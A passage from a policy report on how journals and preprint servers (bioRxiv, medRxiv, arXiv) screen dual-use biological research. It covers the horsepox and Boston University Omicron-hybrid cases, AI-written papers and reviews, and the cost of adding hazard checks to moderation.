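Musunuri and colleagues also list the horsepox case. A group that had worked on horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, as a possible vaccine submitted a paper to *PLOS ONE*. The journal's dual-use committee cleared the paper, and the journal published it in full in 2018. Critics thought the work offered little benefit and might make smallpox more accessible.

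Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, argued that the discussion had started too late, but declined to say whether the benefits justified the risks. He wrote that specialists already knew such work was possible, but most other people did not until news coverage of the study spelled out the implications. If other experts had known of the plan beforehand, they could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits. He proposed that reviewers confidentially examine some plans before the experiments begin, starting with the riskiest work on viruses.

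If Esvelt is right about where the hazard lay, redaction would have done little good. The botulinum editors faced a narrower question and could address it by removing a sequence, but the *PLOS ONE* committee could not remove the fact that the project had succeeded, because that was the paper's main claim. The committee could only publish or refuse, and if it refused, the group could still try another journal. It could not control the news coverage either.

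Outsiders can't easily judge whether either decision was correct, because journals seldom publish their reasoning. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* recommends that more journals bring in experts from several disciplines to assess dual-use research of concern and publish the reviewers' comments with the paper. Some journals already publish ordinary reviews, but they would need to edit dual-use reviews first, since a reviewer's explanation of how someone might misuse a finding could be more dangerous than the finding itself.

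### The WHO meeting of September 2025

On 30 September 2025, the WHO brought together major journal publishers, editors and one preprint publisher to compare their practices. The meeting summary in WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes the same basic tools that ASM and Springer Nature use: author declarations, expert review, and a way to escalate hard cases.

The participants said that publishers define dual-use research differently, which makes it hard to treat similar papers alike. They wanted more consistent methods of assessment. This problem has been recognized for at least 17 years. The editors at the 2008 roundtable discussed the need for an international consensus, shared lists of experts and a database of past decisions, and Harris also asked for more consistent methods in 2016.

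Participants also thought that many researchers were unaware of dual-use issues and that technologies such as AI were making risk more complicated to assess. They called for more expertise in emerging fields and better management of sensitive data and code. Code matters because most older journal procedures were designed around a manuscript. The text of a computational paper may contain nothing alarming while the authors deposit a working model elsewhere, so a reviewer who reads only the text will not have assessed the part that someone could misuse.

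The participants also identified alternative publication routes, such as preprints, as a weakness. If editors ask for cuts when a preprint is already online, readers can compare the two versions and see exactly what the editors considered sensitive. A redaction may then do more harm than leaving the text alone.

The WHO cannot compel publishers to adopt a common procedure. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, earlier WHO consultations led to a recommendation that publishers promote and practise "a culture of biorisk management". A WHO question-and-answer document issued in February 2026 again includes publishers and editors among those who share responsibility for dual-use research. Neither text provides a contact for editors who need advice on a difficult manuscript.

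### AI-written peer reviews

All these procedures depend on a knowledgeable person reading the manuscript, which is becoming less certain. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, analysed about 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

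The company has a commercial interest in the problem, and detection software makes mistakes. The share in biology may also be lower, since machine-learning researchers use LLMs more readily than most scientists and have an unusually heavy reviewing load. Even a much lower share would matter for hazard screening, because ASM relies partly on reviewers to tick a box when something worries them. A reviewer who asks an LLM only about the quality of the science and pastes in its assessment may not think about misuse, and so may leave the box blank.

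Publishers have objected to AI-written reviews mostly because of confidentiality. Springer Nature and Elsevier have told reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools, and in 2023 NIH banned its reviewers from using such tools to analyse grant applications. The publishers adopted their rules to protect authors' unpublished ideas, but the rules also have a security benefit. A reviewer who uploads a manuscript gives a copy to an outside company, possibly before editors have decided whether to redact it. A journal could avoid this by running a model on its own computers.

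An LLM might also do some of this work better than a tired reviewer. It could apply ASM's eight questions to every manuscript, including the thousands that no one suspects, and refer the doubtful ones to an editor. Researchers have begun trying LLMs on abstracts of bioRxiv preprints, but a journal would need to know how a model performs on full manuscripts and whether it detects anything existing checks miss.

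Nobody seems to have measured this for human reviewers either. Experts could agree on a set of manuscripts, a few of them hazardous, and send them to reviewers who did not know the purpose of the test. But the organisers would then be collecting dangerous papers and circulating them to strangers, which is what the screening is meant to prevent. They could use papers that are already public, but reviewers might recognise the famous cases, and an LLM would probably have been trained on them.

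## bioRxiv and medRxiv, which screen for biosecurity risk

Preprint servers are meant to post papers quickly. The staff of openRxiv, the New York organisation that now runs both bioRxiv and medRxiv, usually decide within days whether to post a paper, whereas a journal can spend months on a doubtful manuscript.

bioRxiv's early screening was light. Schloss (2017), in *Preprinting Microbiology*, described a basic check for offensive or unscientific content, after which most papers appeared within about a day. Schloss, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, wanted preprint servers to adopt policies on dual-use research and make them public, since microbiology journals already had procedures and committees for such cases.

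### From upload to posting

In June 2022 both servers published accounts of their screening. According to bioRxiv (2022), staff with scientific and editorial expertise first check that the authors filled in the form properly, that the paper is within the server's scope, and that it contains no photographs of patients or other obvious identifying details. Software also checks the text for plagiarism and material that has already appeared online.

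The staff accept only research articles that contain data and turn away reviews, opinion pieces and step-by-step protocols. The rule on protocols is about scope, but it may also help security. Smith and Sandbrink worried that recipe-like instructions could let less qualified people attempt risky procedures.

Affiliates, volunteers who lead their own research groups, carry out the second stage. They consider whether the manuscript presents biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. If an Affiliate has doubts on either point, the paper goes back to the staff for discussion.

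medRxiv works in much the same way, except that its Affiliates are clinicians and other health professionals. Its staff have more to check at the first stage because the papers concern patients. As medRxiv (2022) explains, they look for approval or an exemption from an independent ethics body, for details such as travel histories that could identify someone, and for a registration number if the study is a clinical trial. Screening usually takes two to four days, compared with 24 to 48 hours at bioRxiv. Weekends, holidays and difficult papers can make it longer at both.

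At any point, staff can take a manuscript to the server's founders, particular Affiliates or outside advisers. They may then return it to the authors with a list of concerns, or decline it, saying it would be better shared after peer review. bioRxiv gives this reason most often when it fears the findings could harm the public.

The question about public harm covers both false claims that readers might believe and accurate findings that someone might misuse. The examples that the servers gave in 2022 were of the first kind. bioRxiv mentioned papers disputing the link between tobacco and cancer, and medRxiv mentioned papers that might discourage people from following public health measures. Neither account mentioned dual-use research, although other pages on both sites covered it. An Affiliate guided by these examples would be more likely to stop a false claim about a vaccine than accurate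 findings about a pathogen that could be misused.

Waiting for peer review also works better against unsupported alarming claims than against claims that are dangerous because they are right. Reviewers may well find that an alarming claim has no support, in which case the delay has protected the public. If a dangerous claim is right, they will probably confirm it, and the journal may then publish it in full. In that case the server gains time and a second set of readers, who may or may not think about misuse.

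bioRxiv declined about 5% of submissions in 2022, for all causes combined. That includes papers outside its scope and papers of the wrong type, which have nothing to do with security. Neither server appears to have published a separate figure for biosecurity, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff decline a handful of papers a year on those grounds or a few hundred.

### How the policies looked from outside in 2022

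Two months before the servers published those accounts, Smith and Sandbrink reported what they could learn from submission guidelines, FAQs and similar public pages, in an investigation they called preliminary.

bioRxiv told authors that it checked for material that might pose "a health or biosecurity risk", but Smith and Sandbrink found no public explanation of what counted as one. They did find several posted papers on engineering viruses, and took this as a sign of a fairly permissive standard. That inference is weaker than it looks. The posted papers show what the screeners let through, but nobody outside has seen the papers they refused, and some of the posted work may have had benefits that the screeners thought decisive.

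medRxiv's policy was more specific. It listed dual-use studies among the material that could endanger patients or the public. When the server opened in 2019, one of its founders said it would "almost certainly not post" studies of pathogens that could cause harm, and it did decline work on pathogens with pandemic potential. During the COVID-19 pandemic it began accepting work on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes the disease, because its operators wanted knowledge about new variants to spread quickly.

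The change made sense because SARS-CoV-2 was already infecting people everywhere and health authorities needed to know what each variant could do. It also made the screeners' job harder, because they had previously been able to decline a paper largely on the basis of the pathogen it dealt with. They now had to judge what each SARS-CoV-2 study revealed.

One of Smith and Sandbrink's two proposals was that servers should require authors to declare that their work has no dual-use potential, and reject papers without the declaration. This would at least make authors consider the question, but like the journals' declarations, it relies on them understanding it.

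The other proposal was that servers should share their flags, so that if one flagged a paper as potentially concerning, the others would agree not to post it until it had gone through suitable peer review. Preprint servers are far more concentrated than journals, of which there are thousands, so a few large operators could agree on a policy that covered most preprints. Smith and Sandbrink thought funders and universities would also have to steer authors towards servers with adequate screening, since authors have little reason of their own to care which server they use.

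Sharing flags would let every server act on one server's careful review, but a false alarm at one would also keep a harmless paper off the others. The operators would therefore need a common definition of concern and a quick appeals process. They would also have to protect the flags, since a list of papers that experts consider dangerous is an information hazard.

### The Boston University preprint

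On 14 October 2022 a team led by Mohsan Saeed, a virologist at Boston University, posted a preprint on bioRxiv that drew an inquiry from NIH that month. The team wanted to know why the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 caused milder disease than the original virus, so they made a hybrid of the two and tested it in mice. Within three days of the posting, the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, had reported that scientists had created a "new deadly Covid strain" with an 80% kill rate.

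The figure came from the preprint, but it described mice that are unusually vulnerable to the virus, and the original strain had killed all the mice it infected. The university called the coverage "false and inaccurate" in a statement carried by *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), an article in its own research magazine, The Brink. The university said that its biosafety committee, which includes local residents, and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the research.

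In a second statement, on 18 October, the university said it had no duty to tell NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) about the experiments, for two reasons. First, it said it had paid for them itself, and the NIH grants named in the preprint had only helped to provide tools and equipment. Second, it said the work involved no gain of function, a term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities.

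Whether the second reason holds depends on which virus the hybrid is compared with. The hybrid was less lethal to the mice than the original virus but more lethal than Omicron, which killed none. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist quoted in CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review*, called the experiments "unquestionably" gain of function but added that the term covers many harmless experiments. The hybrid killed eight of ten mice and the original virus killed six of six, according to Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*. With so few animals, that difference could easily be chance. Saeed said that tests in cells had also shown the hybrid to be weaker.

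The city was more cautious than the university. A spokesperson for the Boston Public Health Commission told CBS News that it had approved the scientists' research protocol in March 2020. The commission was now reviewing the application materials to confirm that the scientists had followed the protocol and that the work had proper oversight. Omicron did not appear until late 2021, so the protocol as first approved cannot have described this experiment.

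NIH said NIAID had neither reviewed nor funded the experiments. NIH was examining whether they still fell under its grants policy or under a 2017 federal framework for reviewing research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the forerunner of the PEPP rules. The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research* also reports that Emily Erbelding, who directed NIAID's division of microbiology and infectious diseases, said the institute would have wanted to discuss the plans in advance. She said it could have sent them to the federal review committee if they met the framework's definition.

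The formal inquiry was narrower than these statements suggested. Lauer (2022), the NIH official responsible for research grants to outside institutions, wrote to the university on 20 October to ask why the preprint cited five NIH grants and how each was connected to the experiments. He wanted an answer within five days.

Waters (2022), the university's head of research, replied on 25 October that the authors had been right to cite two grants for shared equipment but should not have cited the other three. The team had used tools and materials that those three helped to develop, but the experiments did not arise directly from the grants or fall within their scope. She described Saeed as a junior academic who had taken an "understandably broad view" of whom to thank. The university would ask the authors to post a corrected version.

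That correction is the only formal outcome on record. Neither NIH nor the city seems to have published a conclusion about whether the experiments needed further review. The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* stressed that NIH's questions about citations were unrelated to the safety of the work.

Those questions still mattered because the 2017 framework applied only to federally funded research. If the grants had not paid for the experiments, NIH had little basis for demanding a review, however risky the work might have been. The letters therefore dealt with who had paid and did not settle whether anyone outside Boston should have assessed the risk.

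*Coronavirus ‘chimera’ made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly* (Achenbach, 2023) reported that *Nature* published a longer version of the study on 11 January 2023. According to Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Discover New SARS-CoV-2 Weak Spot*, the team had written the preprint in March 2022 and posted it as part of the journal's publication process. The final paper had a different abstract, included more results, and made clear that the death rates in mice did not apply to people. The headlines might have been less alarming if the preprint's abstract had included that explanation.

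### A failure of screening or a gap upstream

Nothing public shows how bioRxiv's screeners handled the preprint or whether they referred it to anyone, so outsiders can judge only the decision to post it. That decision looks defensible on the question the Affiliates had to answer, which was whether posting could harm the public. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, considered the experiments relatively low-risk for coronavirus research. He told Scientific American that newer variants had already displaced both parent strains, so the hybrid would be unlikely to spread far if it escaped.

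Other laboratories had reported similar work without a public outcry. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration had published one such study the month before, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022) in the *New York Times*. A screener who compared the Boston manuscript with the existing literature would have found little new in the kind of work it described.

Syra Madad, a member of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, told the newspaper that the experiments appeared to meet the criteria for federal review. Some scientists expected that the experiments would have passed such a review. But Madad objected that the right people had not assessed the proposal, and bioRxiv could not have corrected that because the experiments were over by the time it received the manuscript.

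The screeners also had no obvious way to notice the problem. The preprint acknowledged five NIH grants, so a reader might reasonably have assumed NIH knew about the work. If the screeners had held the paper and contacted NIH, the agency and the university could have argued in private. That might have spared the public some alarm, but it would not have changed how the laboratory did the research.

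The gaps in oversight arose before the preprint was posted. The federal framework did not cover work that a university paid for itself, and officials did not generally apply it to experiments that scientists thought of after receiving a grant. For everything else, each institution interpreted the rules on its own. Gillum and Vogel (2022), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* two weeks after the preprint appeared, pointed out that universities had no standard procedure for internal biosafety review. Outside a few tightly regulated areas, they faced no legal penalty for getting it wrong. Reviews therefore tended to come after a study had made headlines. The director of the Boston team conceded that the rules on disclosure were "a murky world" (quoted in Offord, *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*).

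An earlier check was possible. Two virologists at the Texas Biomedical Research Institute planned nearly identical experiments and contacted NIAID first, because they already had a grant from it. NIAID and their local biosafety committee agreed to the work on condition that they stop and report at once if a change made the virus significantly more dangerous. This took little more than a conversation, but it depended on the scientists choosing to ask.

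Unclear rules also held back research that might have been useful. David Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that he had scaled back one project and left its findings unpublished because he worried about how NIAID officials would react. NIAID had not funded those experiments, though it supported related work in his laboratory. He thought other researchers could have learned a lot from the results.

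The declaration that Smith and Sandbrink proposed would probably not have changed anything in Boston. The university insisted that the work enhanced nothing, so the authors would presumably have declared that it had no dual-use potential. A factual question might have worked better. medRxiv already asks which body gave a patient study ethical approval, and bioRxiv could ask who had reviewed an experiment on a dangerous pathogen and whether the funder knew about it. The authors could have answered truthfully that a university committee and the city had approved the work and that NIAID had not seen it. That answer would have given the screeners a reason to inquire further.

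The preprint brought the disagreement into the open, since NIAID had not known what the experiments involved. But it was luck that a tabloid noticed the paper. "There is really no one in charge of scanning the medical literature," Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the *New York Times*. Preprint screeners are better placed than most people to do this, because they see every submission before the public can. But neither server's 2022 account of its procedure included a step for telling a funder or a university about a worrying paper.

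### openRxiv's policy of October 2026

Four years later, the servers' operator, openRxiv, set out its position on AI and gave a fuller statement on misuse in *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), published on 20 October. The document followed discussions with openRxiv's board, its scientific and medical advisers, a working group on in silico research, and researchers more widely. openRxiv describes it as current thinking that may change.

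According to openRxiv, "dedicated human experts" screen potential dual-use research of concern, including in silico work with potential biosecurity risks. They sometimes decide that a paper is better shared after peer review than as a preprint.

This fills two gaps from 2022. In the earlier accounts, Affiliates and any advisers the staff chose to consult judged whether a paper could cause harm, whereas openRxiv now commits to specialist screening. It has also made clear that purely computational work is subject to scrutiny, which matters more as AI tools for biology improve.

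openRxiv still gives no public definition of a biosecurity risk. A detailed list of worrying findings could itself be an information hazard, but general criteria and yearly totals would reveal little. The policy includes neither an author declaration on dual use nor an arrangement for sharing flags with other servers. openRxiv also does not explain how a manuscript reaches the experts. If they see only the papers that staff, Affiliates or software pass on, even perfect experts cannot catch a hazardous paper that the first check misses.

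The rules on authorship are stricter than those on content. Every author must be a verifiable human, which excludes AI systems, and must belong to an organisation that openRxiv can contact if someone alleges fraud or misconduct. These rules are meant to ensure accountability, but they could also help with hazardous findings, because staff would know which institution to call about the samples or follow-up experiments. They disadvantage independent researchers, who may do sound work but have no employer to vouch for them.

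Authors may use AI to design a study, run it, analyse it and write it up. openRxiv says it does not want to penalise this, and notes that AI helps many scientists who are not native English speakers to draft their papers. But it expects authors to shape and check the work and to contribute their own thinking to the interpretation. Large numbers of invented references, or a discussion section written entirely by AI, can lead to further review and refusal. These signs help with quality screening but are of little use for finding hazards, because careful scientists with a dangerous result would check their references.

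Staff make every screening decision, with help from the Affiliates and several automated tools. Authors can appeal if they think staff have wrongly declined their work, and openRxiv promises to keep re-evaluating its tools so that they do not flag papers unfairly.

These safeguards mostly protect authors. Someone whose harmless paper is refused has every reason to complain, and openRxiv can learn from the complaint where its screening is too strict. If the staff post a hazardous paper, its authors will not object, and readers who notice the hazard may stay quiet to avoid drawing attention to it. openRxiv will therefore hear about its false alarms much more often than its misses. If it adjusts its tools in response to complaints and nobody deliberately looks for misses, the tools could become steadily more lenient.

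### The load on the screeners

Having people make every screening decision is practical only while they can keep up with submissions. In August 2025, bioRxiv and medRxiv together received roughly 7,000 a month. *AI Content is Tainting Preprints* (Price, 2025) excerpts a *Nature* article in which Richard Sever, the head of openRxiv, said the two servers turned away more than ten manuscripts a day that seemed formulaic and might have been AI-generated. arXiv estimated at the time that it rejected about 2% of its submissions as products of AI, companies that sell ready-made papers, or both.

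Ten manuscripts a day is about 300 a month, or 4% of submissions, and somewhat less if Sever was counting only working days. In 2022 bioRxiv had declined about 5% for all reasons combined. The figures cover different servers and different years, so they don't measure how much the overall refusal rate had risen. They suggest that formulaic papers, which were probably rare before LLMs were widely available, had become one of the main things the staff turned away. Sever said only that the manuscripts might have been AI-generated, and some people wrote formulaic papers long before they had software to help.

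Hazardous papers are presumably far rarer than formulaic ones. At the rate Nature Publishing Group recorded between 2005 and 2008, the two servers would have found two or three papers a month with dual-use potential in 2025, or about one for every hundred formulaic papers. The real number could be several times higher or lower, because the servers receive a different mix of papers than the publisher did and may apply a different threshold. Even the researchers who scored bioRxiv abstracts with a language model in 2026 could not see the papers the server had refused.

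In October 2026 openRxiv wrote that the "deluge" other archives were experiencing had not yet reached its servers. It had noticed more AI-assisted submissions, and more automated programs collecting papers from its sites, sometimes heavily enough to threaten the service. It reserved the right to limit how many papers an author can submit and to restrict automated access.

A limit on submissions would reduce the screeners' workload without requiring anyone to judge the papers. It would do little about hazards directly, since a single paper can contain a dangerous finding, but it could give screeners more time for each manuscript. Without a limit, a surge in submissions would force openRxiv to recruit more staff and Affiliates, accept longer waits, or give each paper less attention. Authors would notice and complain about longer waits, but nobody outside the screening process would notice if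 an Affiliate cut the time spent on a paper from fifteen minutes to five.

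## arXiv under a surge of AI-written papers

arXiv received more than 40,000 submissions in September 2026, nearly six times as many as bioRxiv and medRxiv together were receiving per month a year earlier. Most are in physics, mathematics and computer science, where a biosecurity problem is unlikely. But arXiv also has a section for quantitative biology, and researchers who build AI models for biology often post their papers under computer science. How arXiv decides what to post therefore matters for hazardous research too.

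### How arXiv moderates

Anyone submitting to an arXiv subject for the first time needs an endorsement, usually from an established arXiv author in the field. The endorser should know the submitter or look at the paper, but doesn't have to read it in detail or check that it is correct. Endorsement is meant to keep out people with no connection to research. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told Scientific American that the server sometimes receives papers from people who claim to have "proved Einstein wrong".

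Each paper then goes to volunteer moderators, who hold the highest degree in their subject. In 2023 arXiv had 205 moderators for 153 subject categories, supported by 21 staff. The moderators check that the paper belongs in its category, that the authors prepared it carefully, and that it contains original research of interest to people in the field. They can move it to another category or decline it. Authors can appeal, but arXiv does not give them feedback on the paper, and it stresses that moderation is not peer review.

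arXiv's moderation policy contains nothing about dangerous content. The grounds it lists for declining a paper include plagiarism, falsified data, a lack of originality, offensive images, copyright problems and too many submissions from one person. It does not mention dual-use research, biosecurity or the misuse of findings, and it does not ask authors to declare any such risk. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, and arXiv reserves the right to decline or remove anything, so a moderator who noticed a hazardous paper could stop it. But the policy does not ask moderators to look for one or tell them whom to consult, whereas openRxiv has human experts screen potential dual-use research.

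Two of arXiv's general rules would also affect a hazardous paper. The first is that moderators must keep submissions confidential. This limits how far a dangerous manuscript spreads, but a moderator who wanted to warn the authors' university would presumably need an exception from arXiv. The second is that once arXiv announces a paper, it considers requests for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to post it. It may withdraw a paper that breaks its policies, but no rule covers a request from an author who realises after the announcement that a finding is dangerous.

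### From 10,000 papers a month to 42,000

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server's announcement of its latest limits. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Much of the second came at the end, since the total for September 2025 was about 26,000.

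Submissions have grown unevenly across fields. Those to the artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to Avasthi (2026), an open-science advocate who criticises arXiv's response. Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, reports the sixfold increase for computer science as a whole, but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that arXiv's total submissions only doubled.

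Staff workload has grown faster than the number of papers. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. In all of 2023, arXiv handled about 30,000 tickets, roughly one for every seven papers.

AI accounts for only part of the surge. Submissions were rising long before LLMs, and some recent papers report real research that AI helped people finish sooner. But Boboris writes that AI has removed a practical limit on how fast one person can produce papers. Moderators used to rein in the few authors who far exceeded that limit.

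### What fluent prose hides

Even before the surge, moderators had little time for each paper. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv in 1991, told Singh (2025), a researcher at the institute Data & Society, that arXiv practised "career review" more than peer review. A moderator might skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. Experienced moderators could often tell at a glance whether an author knew the field's literature, methods and recurring arguments. This worked because people who wrote like specialists usually had years of training in the field.

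LLMs have made that inference unsafe. Ginsparg recalled that during a hike, his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced a professional-looking paper with figures and references, though his son had supplied no technical content. Ginsparg said the abstract and individual paragraphs of such papers can look reasonable. Readers notice the problems only when they follow the argument and find that steps are missing, or that the conclusion never returns to the grand claims of the introduction. He thought good prose might even become a warning sign.

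Other servers have the same problem. engrXiv (2025), which hosts engineering preprints, described papers "coherent enough to pass a casual glance" and said it had declined roughly half of its submissions. An interview study of moderation at 13 preprint servers, summarised on the review site PREreview, is titled "Does it feel like a scientific paper?", and LLMs are very good at producing text that feels like one.

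In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), Richard She ran Pangram, the detector also used on the ICLR peer reviews, on the main text of papers from 13 well-known journals, excluding the methods sections. As a control, he tested 1,000 papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Pangram classified all of them as human-written. Of the papers published in 2025, 12.4% contained at least one passage that Pangram classified as AI-written. Only six of 5,077 appeared to be entirely AI-written, and none of the six disclosed it.

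The true share is probably higher than 12.4%. The detector identified seven of ten abstracts rewritten by an AI model released weeks earlier, and authors who thoroughly revise an AI draft may leave nothing to detect. Journal papers also take a year or more to appear, so those published in 2025 reflect older habits. However, the figure can't be assumed to apply to arXiv, which covers different subjects and whose papers have not been through a journal's editors.

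AI-written text is also a poor reason to refuse a paper. The detector found it in 32% of papers from South Korean institutions and 26% from Chinese ones, but only 7.4% from US ones. Richard She thinks many authors who use AI do so because English is not their first language. A server that refused papers for containing AI text would mostly penalise them.

Invented references are firmer evidence of carelessness, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and two other collections. Some references had always been untraceable because of typing errors and database gaps, so the study measured the increase over the pre-LLM rate. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.21% on bioRxiv. Most of the affected papers had only a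 few invented references among many real ones, so the problem extended beyond a few worthless papers.

Ginsparg was a co-author, and the team could also examine 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. These had 4.5 times the rate of non-existent references found in accepted papers, so moderators were evidently filtering out weaker work. Still, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references got past them. Moderators are not expected to check reference lists, so this is not a criticism of them. But they are not asked to look for hazards either, and hazards are much harder to spot than non-existent references, which a database search would reveal.

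Fluent prose also makes hazard screening harder. Moderators could once recognize a nonsense paper by its writing and dismiss its alarming claims without assessing their danger. Now a nonsense paper about a pathogen may read as well as a real one, so a specialist has to work out whether the research is sound before deciding whether it could do harm. The specialist's time is wasted whenever the paper turns out to be nonsense.

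### Four rules in a year

Between October 2025 and October 2026 arXiv introduced or tightened four rules. They deal with quality, accountability and volume.

The first came on 31 October 2025, when the computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. These papers are easy to produce with an LLM because they need no new experiment or proof. The rule relies on outside reviewers, many of whom now use LLMs themselves. It would stop a hazardous survey only if the reviewers had thought about misuse, and most leading AI journals have no policy on misuse.

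On 21 January 2026 arXiv tightened its endorsement rules. Until then, an email address from a university or other research institution was enough for a first submission. Newcomers now need an established author in their field to endorse them, though some still qualify automatically. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, automatic endorsement requires both an institutional address and a claim to authorship of an earlier arXiv paper that a co-author submitted. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the change was mainly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported.

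Endorsement favours people with colleagues in the field, which makes it a reasonable guide to quality, though it is hard on capable outsiders. It does little to screen out hazardous work, at least in laboratory biology, because the groups best able to produce a dangerous result are established and well equipped, and their members can easily find an endorser. The groups that published the H5N1 papers, for example, would easily have been endorsed.

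In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chaired arXiv's computing section, said the ban would apply when there was "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked what an LLM wrote. Examples would include invented references and a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user, such as a note that the numbers in a table were only illustrative. Such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper," he wrote in a post quoted by Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

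Dietterich said that after the ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a peer-reviewed outlet before posting it. By July the policy sounded more flexible. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspended author could ask for reinstatement after a year, and that arXiv would require peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three papers. All co-authors who agreed to be listed share responsibility. For a paper from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration.

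The ban rewards authors who check their work. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, supported the aim but doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv papers contained 3,353 non-existent references in August 2025 alone. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. Richardson argued that authors would have little reason to change if staff pursued only a few cases. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin was more positive because she thought the ban would mainly affect paper mills, companies that produce papers for sale. The ban does little about hazards, for the same reason that openRxiv's check for invented references does little about them.

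The fourth rule took effect on 1 October 2026. Each submitter may now submit at most two new papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once, in all subjects. Moderators had previously limited individual authors at their own discretion. The rule applies regardless of how careful a paper is, and favours authors who write little or submit only their best work. It could help with hazards only indirectly, as could the limit that openRxiv has reserved the right to set.

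The author cap had not reduced total submissions by the end of its first month. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. One month is too short to judge the policy. The total might have risen further without the cap, and nobody has published figures on whether the mix of papers improved.

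### The dispute over the cap

The cap's defenders and critics agree that a small group of authors causes most of the trouble. Dietterich, now chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that "a relatively small proportion of authors" submit large numbers of poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. He presents the cap as a matter of fairness to authors who submit good work.

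Avasthi draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that if a few authors cause the problem, arXiv should restrict those authors. A laboratory that produces three papers from two years' work now has to spread them over two months, and a student posting the chapters of a thesis may have to do the same. arXiv counts rejected papers towards the limit because rejections take moderators' time too, so a mistaken rejection can use up half of an author's monthly allowance.

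She objects more broadly that arXiv has set the pace of publication by the number of volunteers it has. A scientist using AI and laboratory automation may now get from a question to an answer in days, and the people working fastest will reach the limit first. She also disputes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope". A single figure with its data, or a failed experiment, can save another laboratory months, and sharing such results early is a large part of what preprints are for. But arXiv also reports that more authors are dividing one study into several papers, and that it receives a growing number of dense, AI-written papers.

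Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi replies that arXiv should have introduced better tools instead, and that it has given no criteria for lifting the cap. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that possible methods exist, but that testing them and building them into a working system takes a lot of effort, and that they soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt. This may explain why the tools weren't ready.

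Avasthi has the better argument on fairness, since arXiv already had the power to limit individual authors. But using that power means identifying those authors and defending each decision, which takes staff time that arXiv lacks. A uniform cap needs almost no judgement. The cap is easier to defend as an emergency measure than as a permanent one, and arXiv would strengthen its case by saying what must improve before it lifts the cap.

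As one alternative, Avasthi suggests faster posting for papers that link their claims to raw data, code, protocols and a record of what AI tools did. These are hard to fake in bulk, so they would help moderators recognise real research. In a small number of biology papers, though, managed access is meant to protect this same material. A server that adopted the idea would need an exception that let authors show sensitive files to a reviewer without posting them.

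### What a hazard check would cost

Suppose arXiv asked its moderators to spend two extra minutes on every paper considering whether someone could misuse it. At September's volume of 40,363 papers, this would take about 1,345 hours a month, slightly more than eight people working full time could do. If arXiv still had the 205 moderators it had in 2023, each would have to volunteer another six and a half hours a month.

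In two minutes, a moderator could reread the abstract and glance at the methods, but could not find out how much of the result was already public. Most of the effort would go to papers on subjects such as galaxies and prime numbers, which pose no biological risk.

Checking only the relevant subjects would take far less work. arXiv's listing *Authors and titles for October 2025* has 15,237 entries under computer science, possibly including papers whose main subject is something else. With roughly 26,000 submissions to arXiv the month before, this suggests that computer science makes up about 60% of the total. The table's other inputs are illustrative assumptions: that 3% of submissions are in quantitative biology, that the two groups do not overlap, and that software can pick out the 5% of computer science papers that deal with biology.

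| Papers checked | Number a month | Hours at 2 minutes each | Hours at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 40,363 | 1,345 | 6,727 |
| All computer science and quantitative biology | 25,429 | 848 | 4,238 |
| Quantitative biology, plus computer science papers that deal with biology | 2,422 | 81 | 404 |
| Quantitative biology only | 1,211 | 40 | 202 |

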